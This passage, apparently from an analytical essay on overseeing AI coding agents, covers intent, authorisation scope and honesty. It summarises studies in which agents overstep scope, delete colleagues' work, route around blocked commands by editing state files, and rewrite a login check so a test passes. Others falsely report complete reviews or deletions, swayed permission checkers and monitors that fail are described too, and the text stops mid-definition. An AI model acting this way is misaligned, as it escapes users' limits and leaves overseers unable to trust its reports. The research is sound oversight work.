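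An overseer can often act without resolving this, because whether an action should go ahead is a separate question from whether the agent is right to take it. McMahan, who thinks intention bears on permissibility, imagines a commander with a justified target and two pilots. One would fly for the right reason but would probably be shot down or miss. The other would hit the target, but would do so only to kill the children in the hospital. McMahan thinks the commander may send the second pilot, even though that pilot will be acting impermissibly. Alec Walen similarly argues against Thomson that even if others may encourage an act regardless of the agent's intent, it does not follow that the agent may perform it regardless of intent.

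In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants to kill his dying wife and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. McMahan would encourage him to give it to her. Similarly, an overseer who knows that a deletion is harmless, and that the user asked for it, can let it through even if the agent hoped to hurt someone.

The commander and Alfred's advisers know what will happen, whereas an agent's overseer often doesn't. Even Scanlon, as Lillehammer reports, grants in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that intentions have "predictive significance". If I break a promise in order to harm you, you have reason to worry about what I will do next. An overseer who discovered Alfred's plan would be glad that he handed over the medicine but would not leave him in charge of the next dose. For most actions, then, the practical case for judging intent is that it helps predict what the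 agent will do next, and this holds whether or not intent affects permissibility.

### Definitions that can be computed

To test for intent, an overseer needs a definition that does not rely on intuition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple idea: an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had that outcome been settled anyway. Let U(a) be the expected value to the agent of doing a. By doing a, the agent intends to affect a set of outcomes O if

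U(a) ≤ max U(a′, with O fixed as a would leave it),

where the maximum is over a reference set of alternatives a′, and no smaller part of O satisfies the condition. An outcome also counts if it belongs to such a set, which allows for an agent that acts for several reasons at once.

Suppose a tidy agent values freed disk space at 10 and is indifferent to the colleague's work. A saboteur values the loss of the work at 10 and is indifferent to the space. Running the delete command costs either of them 1, so deleting `search-test` is worth 9 to both. The alternative is to do nothing:

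| Outcome guaranteed in advance | Value of doing nothing, tidy agent | Value of doing nothing, saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Disk space freed | 10 | 0 |
| Colleague's work lost | 0 | 10 |

The tidy agent intended to free the space, because it would do better by doing nothing if the space were certain to be freed anyway. It did not intend the loss of the work, because it would be just as keen to delete if that loss were guaranteed. By the same test, the saboteur intended the loss of the work but not the freeing of the space.

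Whether an agent intended a result depends on the alternatives in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same but would have pleased his parents instead, he intends only to impress her.

Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people onto a side track that loops back towards them, so the five survive only if the trolley hits a man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts it intends the hit but not the death, whereas if one variable covers both, the person intends the death.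 The old problem of how to treat harms very close to what an agent intends therefore becomes a problem of choosing variables, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model.

Ward and colleagues fix a different problem. Suppose a video recommender receives the highest reward when its user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make the user fall asleep. Under the earlier definition of intending a particular result, the recommender still intends the user to fall asleep, because that is the best result it considers possible. Ward and colleagues' definition counts a result as intended only if the agent's decision causes it, according to the agent's model of the world.

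All these definitions leave out harm that an agent foresees but doesn't care about. In Ward and colleagues' example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money. He knows the fire will destroy Alice's car, but he doesn't intend to destroy it. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. An overseer who wants to protect users' files needs this broader definition, because the tidy agent destroys as much work as the saboteur.

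### Comparing what an agent did with what it could have done

The calculation above requires the agent's values, which nobody can extract from a trained model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the tester guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun in effect ran this test. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to changes and departs from its alternative only for a strict gain. Real models meet these conditions only roughly, if at all.

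Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, instead compare the agent with other agents that might have been in its place. Let P_max be the highest probability of some event that any reasonable way of acting could produce from a given state, P_min the lowest, and P_agent the probability under the agent's actual way of acting. The scope of agency σ and the intention-quotient ρ are

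σ = P_max − P_min

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

The scope measures how much the agent could influence the event. The quotient is 1 if the agent acted as though it were trying to bring the event about, and 0 if it acted as though it were trying to prevent it. For a whole trajectory, the method averages the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent had more influence.

Suppose the event is the permanent loss of the work on `search-test`, and that a scheduled clean-up was about to remove the branch anyway. Two agents behave identically in that situation. An investigator then works out what each would have done without the clean-up:

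| Situation | P_min | P_max | P_agent, first agent | P_agent, second agent | σ | ρ, first agent | ρ, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up scheduled | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No clean-up | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first row is weak evidence, despite the high quotients, because neither agent could have made much difference. The second row separates them.

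Cano Córdoba and colleagues applied this to a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck blocked its view. They required a scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion, and a quotient of at least 0.75 before calling it evidence of intent. The collision alone gave a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of only 0.18. They then varied the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and the truck's presence. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient averaged about 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, which met both thresholds for evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. For a second driving program, the result was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios, with a quotient of 0.53. A third had a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against intent.

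A high quotient means that the car drove much like a car trying to hit someone. A car built to hurry, with no regard for pedestrians, might also score high. The method also needs a correct model of the relevant surroundings. Modeling one pedestrian crossing took about 120,000 states, and a company's servers would be far harder to model. The method seems better suited to investigating an accident than to approving commands. Cano Córdoba's thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents it as a way to assess responsibility after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm.

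### Why the same behaviour fits different beliefs and aims

Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that they can offer only incomplete evidence of intent, partly because they do not know what the agent believes. A little arithmetic shows how serious this is. Suppose an agent gains b from tidying up, believes with probability p that a branch holds unique work, and counts the loss of such work as a cost c. It deletes the branch if

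b > p · c.

Suppose the benefit of deleting is b = 1. An agent that cares a lot about the work (c = 50) but is nearly sure that it is safe (p = 0.01) deletes, because the expected loss, pc, is only 0.5. An agent that hardly cares about the work (c = 0.5) and is nearly sure that it will be lost (p = 0.9) also deletes, because its expected loss is 0.45. The deletion shows only that pc is below 1, which is true for infinitely many pairs of belief and aim.

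An overseer can learn more by changing what the agent knows. If both agents first see proof that the branch holds unique work, p becomes 1 for both. The caring agent compares 1 with 50 and keeps the branch, while the other compares 1 with 0.5 and deletes it. Testing an agent across varied situations works the same way.

Testing intent by giving an agent new information works only if the information changes the agent's belief but not its aim. Ward and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-4, which is now far out of date. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Under the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it stopped once the user had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations, both consistent with GPT-4's replies. GPT-4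 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, so it had not meant to teach anything dangerous. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

A capable agent might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Passing more tests of the same kind would then add little evidence of how it behaves when it isn't being tested.

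### Written reasoning and internal probes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can indicate beliefs and aims that their behaviour leaves unclear. If the agent writes "search-test is already merged, so I can remove it", the overseer can treat this as a belief the agent may hold and check it against the repository. In another of Ward and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had to make a user say "banana" and learned that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". It wrote that it needed "monkey" first, steered the conversation until the user said it, and then moved on to "banana". The written plan and the behaviour supported each other.

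The agent's text is useful as evidence only if it reflects the process that produced the action. A model may do part of its thinking without writing it down, or write something that does not match its reasons. Anthropic keeps the agent's prose away from Claude Code's classifier for a related reason. An investigator looking for the agent's motives may still want to read that prose, without trusting all of it.

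Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. If a model could plan a whole task without writing anything down, the overseer would have only its actions to judge by, and the same actions can result from many combinations of belief and aim.

Overseers can also examine a model's activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes as it runs. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some feature in them, such as whether the model treats a statement as false. Probes don't rely on what the model writes, but training them requires examples in which the designers already know the model's beliefs or goals, and they usually have to stage these. A probe that detects staged betrayals may therefore be detecting signs of the staging rather than an intent to betray.

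Outcomes can also bias human labels of intent. People are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Reviewers who label recorded runs could therefore mark the agent that destroyed three weeks of work as malicious and the one that deleted an empty branch as careless, even if both acted for the same reason. A probe or monitor trained on those labels would partly learn to measure how bad the outcome was.

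### Why not just block harmful acts?

Intent is hard to establish, so an overseer might prefer to ignore it and stop harmful actions regardless of who proposes them or why. For example, a delay on deletions protects a database from both typing errors and sabotage, and nobody has to decide which occurred. The overseer also avoids punishing an agent for motives it may not have.

No list of harmful acts is complete. The filters that blocked `rm` and let `find -delete` through failed against agents that were mostly trying to finish a job. An agent that intends harm has a reason to search for what the list omits, so a gate's miss rate on accidents may be a poor guide to how well it would stop that agent. Suppose a gate misses 5% of harmful actions. A single accidental one has a 5% chance of getting through, but if an agent tries fifty routes to the same harm, each with an independent 5% chance,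 the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Stopping the agent for good after three blocked attempts reduces that probability to about 14%.

A limit on attempts works because persistence is some evidence of an agent's goal. By the reasoning of Ward and colleagues' test, an agent that keeps trying different ways to delete the same files, and stops only when they are gone, was probably aiming at the deletion. An agent that wanted disk space should accept space from somewhere else, which the overseer can check by offering it some. But persistence can also come from zeal, as it probably did for the blocked agents in the experiment that Dantas and colleagues cite.

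An overseer can make many decisions about single actions without considering intent, especially when the effects are known and reversible. Intent is harder to ignore when the overseer is deciding how much access to give an agent, or whether to let it work where few acts are explicitly forbidden. Some requirements also refer directly to the agent's state of mind. Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the agent believes, and whether poor performance is deliberate depends on what the agent was trying to do.

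## Does an action show whether it was authorised?

Scope adherence also depends on a state of mind, but the principal's rather than the agent's. An agent adheres to its scope if it does only what the principal has authorised, explicitly or implicitly. A well-meaning agent can overstep by misreading a request, and an agent with its own aims can follow its instructions for as long as doing so serves those aims.

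The four views differ in whether they can show that an action was authorised. Suppose an agent deletes `search-test`, a branch that contains only abandoned experiments. The deletion was in scope if the user asked the agent to remove both old branches, but not if the user asked it to remove only `login-fix`. The command and the resulting repository are identical in both cases, and the agent may even have had the same honest belief that the user wanted both branches gone. An overseer who looks only at the action, the result or the agent's intent therefore can't tell the cases apart. An overseer who reads the whole trajectory can, because it starts with the user's request, as long as the log records what the user allowed.

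### Authorisation as a relation

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a scheme from the US standards agency NIST, in which authorisation depends on who is acting, what the action is, which object it affects and the environment. A command often gives only part of this information. For example, `scancel 4812` gives an action and a job number, but not whose job it is or whether it runs on a production system. Even a full description doesn't contain the permission itself, which has to come from the principal.

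Qu and colleagues build this relation into their definition of an overeager action. An operation op is overeager if

op ∉ A and (ΔΣ_write ≠ ∅ or ΔΣ_read ∩ R_sensitive ≠ ∅).

A is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. The condition in brackets is that op must change something or read from a listed sensitive place, which an overseer can check with logs and snapshots. It is harder to check whether op is in A, because nobody writes down what a prompt authorises implicitly.

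In one scenario, a test of an administrator's page failed with the message "unauthorized". The user asked Claude Code to make the test pass, but didn't say that the login check had to keep working. Claude Code rewrote the check to let everyone through, then reported that it had found and fixed the root cause.

### One call, two sources

An instruction gives an agent authority only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. Ray used 123 pairs of cases built from AgentDojo to test whether language models used as judges take this into account. The two cases in each pair had the same proposed call, arguments and surrounding text, and differed only in which passage came from the user and which from the output of an untrusted tool. The call was authorised only if the instruction for it came from the user.

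A judge's score was the share of pairs in which it rated the unauthorised call as riskier, with ties counting as half. A judge given only the call must rate both members of a pair the same, so it scores 0.5, no better than chance. With the context included, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.561 and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.967. The smaller model tied on 108 pairs and got the other 15 right. The larger one got 116 right, tied on 6 and got 1 wrong.

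The score of 0.5 follows from the design alone, but the experiment also shows that even a fairly small model can use the source of an instruction once someone has labelled it. In practice, attackers try to fake the source. In a separate test, Ray took 35 descriptions of forbidden tasks and added to each a short claim that an administrator had already approved it. The share of tasks let through rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges, but not for Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

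Auto mode's verdicts also depend on where an instruction comes from. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, had Claude Code propose chosen calls. Auto mode blocked some of these calls when the instruction to propose them was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, but allowed every one when the same instruction was in the user's message.

### Removing the statement of consent

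Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions to find out how much agents rely on being told their limits. The versions were identical except that one prompt included a block setting out the scope of the user's consent. Without the block, the share of Claude Code's runs with an overeager action rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

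Qu and colleagues see this as a warning to test designers. If the prompt spells out the limits, the test measures whether an agent can follow them but gives little evidence of whether it can work them out for itself.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 500 scenarios in the main benchmark differed in how explicitly the prompt stated the limits, but also in four other features, such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files. On this benchmark, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs when the prompt gave no limits and in 11.8% when it named what was out of scope, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team regenerated the small set from a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 without the consent block overstepped in 6.6% of runs instead of 21.1%.

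The choice of product made a larger difference in the main benchmark. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands with the same three models. Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as a framework that asks before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of its runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands. OpenHands also completed the most tasks, so inactivity doesn't explain its low rates.

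The team had switched off interactive confirmation, including in OpenHands, so nobody was there to approve or refuse anything, and asking for approval can't be credited for OpenHands's better result. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reversed the ranking. It found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. OpenHands was the worst of the same four products, averaging 36.2%, while the other three averaged between 11.2% and 16.1%.

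Several differences between the two studies could explain the reversal. SNARE steers each agent towards the kinds of scenario in which it has overreached most often, so its rates measure how easily testers can provoke overreach, not how common it is in ordinary work. It also counts any run that adds or deletes a file, even if the user would have welcomed the change. To put agents under pressure, it sometimes adds a line such as "Feel free to clean up anything else" without changing the list of forbidden outcomes. A user who wrote that has arguably authorised some of what SNARE counts as overreach. Both teams use almost the same formula, but their results depend heavily on how they define A.

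### A stress test of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark that tests auto mode on ambiguous requests. Each of its 128 prompts asks an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files (artifacts). Some prompts name a single target, and others refer loosely to a range of ticket numbers. An answer key lists the targets the agent may touch.

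The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. The key marked 142 of these as out of scope, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on and 29.7% with no gate.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project freely. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file that recorded the system's state instead, with the same effect. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it judged, missing 70.3% of those out of scope and wrongly blocking 31.9% of the rest.

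Those two rates add up to about 100%, as they would if the classifier blocked actions at random. A checker that blocks a share q of all actions regardless of scope misses 1 − q of the out-of-scope ones and wrongly blocks q of the others, so the two rates always sum to 1. On these tasks, then, the classifier's verdicts carried almost no information about which actions the key permitted. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacted to how sweeping a command looked. It rarely flagged a command to delete one named branch that belonged to somebody else, but it flagged commands with several targets more often.

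Anthropic's much lower miss rate of 17% came from real use. AmPermBench is designed with permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so its results show how the classifier handles hard cases, not how often it fails in ordinary use.

### Rules that nobody had stated

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, looked for the cause of such failures. They ran the AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of three products and recorded every action and verdict. The checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, and wrongly blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the authorised ones. Each pair of figures again adds up to roughly 100%, which means the checkers blocked authorised and out-of-scope actions at similar rates, and they found no significant difference between the two.

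One possible cause was weak checker models, so the team sent the same recorded requests to a stronger model from each vendor. Misses rose slightly, from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests for a second-stage verdict, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

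Yang and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that the checkers saw too little information. They had nine models judge the same actions under a common procedure. The models first saw the request and the agent's calls, then also the outputs of its tools, and finally also current facts about each target, such as its owner. The extra information cut wrong blocks from 25% to 16%, but the miss rate stayed at around 60%.

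The main cause was unstated rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't specified whose files to delete. A checker that looked up the owner would have learned that a file belonged to a colleague, but not whether the agent was allowed to delete it.

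Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted environment, owner and component, and had the products' checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | Wrong blocks, original request | Wrong blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
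| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The paper's abstract reports the fall in misses, from 67–92% to 8–26%, for the 132 actions, but the counts behind the percentages cover all 143. The baseline is also noisy. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three passes.

More importantly, the added sentences encode the rules that the researchers used to label the actions. The experiment therefore measures how well checkers apply a complete and correct rule. It doesn't test whether users could write such rules, or what happens when a rule is partly wrong.

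Once the scope was explicit, the other information became useful. These are the miss rates under the common procedure:

| Information given to the checker | Original request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and the agent's calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs as well | 62% | 2% |
| Current facts about the targets as well | 59% | 1% |

When agents cancelled jobs by number, checkers given the scope but no tool outputs missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, because they couldn't tell from the number alone whose job it was. With the outputs added, they missed 4%. To judge scope, an overseer needs to know what the principal allowed and what the command will affect, and may not be able to learn either from the text of the action.

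Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the checkers. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentences, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, where other errors kept the share lower.

### Can an action break an unstated rule?

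One could say that most of those 132 actions broke no rule. In a team where anyone may clear out old files, the same request would have authorised the same deletions. The request and the tool outputs fit both that team and a stricter one, so by the two-cases test they don't show whether the deletions were authorised, and the checker can hardly be faulted for approving them. Ji and colleagues call AmPermBench's answer key "a mechanical application of the prompt's scope constraints", but in the broadest wording the user asks about "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", and the key still marks everyone else's jobs as off limits.

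People can't list everything they don't want an agent to do, so an action isn't authorised just because nobody prohibited it. If it were, vaguer requests would authorise more. Instructions rely on shared expectations, which can authorise actions the instructions don't mention and rule out others. For example, a developer wouldn't accept "you never told me to keep the login check" as an excuse for removing it.

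It would help to know how far people agree about unstated limits. Two reviewers gave the same verdict on 44 of 50 runs from the first study by Qu and colleagues, but they had already seen the automatic verdict, and they saw only the first 200 characters of each prompt. A person also agreed with AmPermBench's labels in 44 of 50 cases, but was applying the same answer key, so the agreement doesn't show that the key matches what a user would mean.

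Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different rules. Nearly every workplace would object to an agent disabling a login check to pass a test, so an agent or a checker can infer that limit without being told. Teams differ on who may delete a colleague's old files. Such a deletion can be out of scope because the principal would object to it, but an overseer can't learn this from the log. Scoring the overseer's approval of that deletion as an ordinary miss treats missing information as poor judgment.

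An overseer can still criticise an agent for guessing. If a request fits three branches equally well, guessing which one to delete is careless, even when the guess is right. The log can show that the agent guessed, even if it doesn't show which branch the user meant.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents guess, using a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. For each of 69 operations tasks, they wrote 32 versions of the request, keeping the environment and the correct action the same. Five combinations of product and model, mostly small models, overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. The share of these runs that were fully correct fell from 67.9% when the request named its target exactly to 8.6% when it described the target most vaguely. Vague wording about what to do lowered the share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

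### Explicit grants

The most direct remedy is for users to say what they allow. The sentences Yang and colleagues added were short. One allowed the agent to delete only artifacts in the development environment that belonged to both the user alex and the component auth. Because a filter like this doesn't list individual objects, a user can write it without knowing exactly what is there. Results from UnderSpecBench suggest that users should take most care when specifying the target.

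Software can also set an agent's permissions before it starts work. In the tests reported in *Ajar*, a permission system called AC4A received one permission for each task before the agent proposed any calls, then checked every call against it. Text the agent reads later can't widen a permission set this way. But a model wrote the permissions, and when a request is vague, the model has to guess the scope just as the agent would.

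A checker also has to treat the grant as binding. Codex's checker rates each action for authorisation and for risk. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects were judged small or reversible. That reasoning might be acceptable in a check for destructive actions, but it is a mistake in a check for scope, since a user can forbid something harmless.

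### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the access it needs for its task. This puts the authorisation in the environment's permissions instead of in the text. If the agent's credentials let it delete only alex's development files, a command to delete anyone else's fails, and no checker has to work out who owns which files. Common rules of this kind belong to the class that, according to Ray, software can check for mistakes in advance and a gate can enforce exactly.

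The restriction has to cover the object, not just one tool. In AmPermBench, removing the command that cancels jobs would have achieved little while the agent could still edit the list of jobs. Shared systems need particular care. In UnderSpecBench, agents exceeded their scope in at most 37.6% of runs on each kind of task that changed one contained object, such as a branch or a build folder. They did so in 59.8% of runs on traffic routing tasks and 77.2% on monitoring tasks, where one change affects many things.

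Least privilege sets only an outer limit on what the agent may do. Alex may have the right to delete all of alex's files but want to keep most of them, so even within that limit the agent has to know what the request covers.

### Asking

When neither the request nor the environment supplies the answer, the agent can ask. Whether it does depends on the model and the software around it. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of its runs inside Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. One small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of its runs inside Codex but in 10.5% inside OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives it an explicit way to ask the user questions.

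The agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but not when the stakes rose. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or production system. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent a definite question to ask, whereas danger alone doesn't. Developers could train agents to ask more readily before large or irreversible changes, or have the software require them to ask.

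Too many questions would bring back the problem that auto mode was meant to solve, since users who face constant permission prompts approve nearly all of them. A question like "Which of these three branches do you mean?" may work better than "Allow this command?" because users can't answer it with a reflexive yes. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often agents would have to ask.

### An experiment to find the limit of inference

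In all of these benchmarks, researchers decided what each request covered. To learn how much of a request's scope an overseer can infer, one would have to ask the people who make the requests. Developers could write requests for their own projects and, before any agent starts, privately mark each file, branch and job as permitted, forbidden or "ask me first". Colleagues, strangers and models would then try to predict the marks, first from the request alone, then with the project's files and tool outputs, and finally with the team's written policies as well.

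If colleagues predicted the marks well and the models didn't, the scope could be inferred and the models would have room to improve. If colleagues also failed, the information would be missing, and the agent could get it only through a grant of permission or by asking the requester. UnderSpecBench varies the wording and keeps the right answer fixed. The new experiment would also need cases where requesters use the same wording in the same project but mean different things.

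Those cases would make the limit measurable. Suppose 100 people ask an agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in identical projects, and 70 of them mean only their own jobs while 30 mean the whole team's. With no other information, even a checker built on a stronger model could do no better than block every cancellation of a colleague's job, which would be right 70 times out of 100.

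## Can a statement be judged honest without knowing what the agent believes?

When a user has not specified what an agent may delete, they rely more on its report of what it deleted. In the branch example, the agent reported that it had removed two old branches whose work was already in the main branch. An overseer who reads this message to judge its honesty faces four separate questions. Did the agent delete these two branches? Was their work in the main branch? Did the agent believe that it was? Does the message mislead the user by leaving something out?

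A reader can answer the first question from the log, which contains the delete command and Git's reply, and the second from the repository, because it is about the world. Neither is enough to answer the third. One agent may have inferred from the branches' age that someone had merged them, while another may have had no view and written the sentence because reports of clean-ups usually contain one like it. Both would leave the same message, log and repository. The answer to the fourth question depends on the listener. A user who assumes that agents check before they delete will take the message to mean that this one did.

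### What the log can show about a report

Agents often misreport their own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models up to five review tasks each, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files fitted within every model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. Software searched the log for lines that occurred in only one file, and counted a file as opened if even one such line had reached the agent.

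Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs they claimed a complete review, in 213 they didn't mention the gap, and in 152 they admitted it, so about four in five incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't describe everyday work.

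Good results on one test of reporting may not carry over to another. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic measured a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews, however, 40 of Fable 5's 53 incomplete runs were misleading.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures for everyday work. Of 435 reports from real coding sessions, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. The team also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them. Only 13.3% misdescribed something in the log, such as a count or a test result, while 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes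 and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a branch that the user's pull request didn't track. The team could not classify another 56 retracted claims because the records didn't establish the relevant facts.

The team's detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim in a report with the trajectory behind it. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 59.7% when just asked to look for unfaithful claims. Checking reports against trajectories already works fairly well, but an unfaithful claim isn't necessarily dishonest.

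Two failures by Gemini 3.1 Pro show the difference between carelessness and likely dishonesty. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the agent submitted a product return, received a forged success message and declared the task finished without checking the order. It was careless, but nothing in the log suggests that it disbelieved its report. In *AgentDecept* (2026), the same model used up its query quota during a Gmail clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. It had evidence that this was false, which makes an honest mistake much less likely.

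Other cases are harder to judge. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents in simulated environments that reported success after making no progress at all. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task, and their behaviour fits both explanations. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers took away an agent's tools and reassigned responsibility for the task. False reports of completion rose in all nine setups, by between 9.2 and 87.6 percentage points. But some models may have used "completed" to mean that nothing remained for them to do, which is not what the overseer meant by the word.

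### Truth as the standard

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose to avoid the question of belief by holding AI systems to the truth instead. They define the two properties as follows:

truthful: for every statement S, states(S) ⇒ true(S)

honest: for every statement S, states(S) ⇒ believes(S).

An overseer can check whether an agent's report about a branch is true by looking at the repository. Judging whether the report is honest requires an account of what an AI system believes, and a developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected might build one whose beliefs nobody could identify.

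Enforcing honesty alone could also backfire. If a system is rewarded for a false statement and penalized only for insincerity, it can get the reward without the penalty by coming to believe the statement. There may also be no single believer to examine. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. Agents that delegate work to other agents raise the same problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate parts of a review, the agents generally opened more files, but for each model, between 83% and 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading. Some of the main agents may have trusted their helpers. A truthfulness standard applies to the whole system, regardless of which part knew the statement was false.

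To avoid punishing honest error, Evans and colleagues target only "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. If the agent had run `git branch --merged` and a faulty tool had wrongly listed `search-test`, its report would be false but not negligent. If it had never checked, the same report probably would be negligent. The overseer doesn't need to know what the agent believed, but cannot apply the standard to the sentence alone and must read the log to find out what information the agent had. The standard also treats a careless agent and a lying one alike, though they deserve different degrees of trust.

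A truthfulness standard also allows statements that are true but misleading. "I removed two old branches" is true even if one of them held three weeks of unmerged work. *AgentDecept* describes a similar case in a music task, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the requested additions, abandoned the requested removals, marked the task complete and reported only the additions. An overseer has to compare the report with the original request to detect the omission.

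Evans and colleagues suggest asking more questions. "Did you check that both branches were merged?" turns the omission into a claim that can be refuted from the log. A user can also ask whether an independent judge would find the earlier answer misleading. This seems a good remedy for a suspicious user, but a user who has been misled has little reason to ask. Software could ask a fixed set of questions after every task, though someone would have to think of them.

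### Deception, term by term

Misleading truths are easier to capture with a definition that includes the listener. Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues gave one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and apply it to simple games. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
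2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

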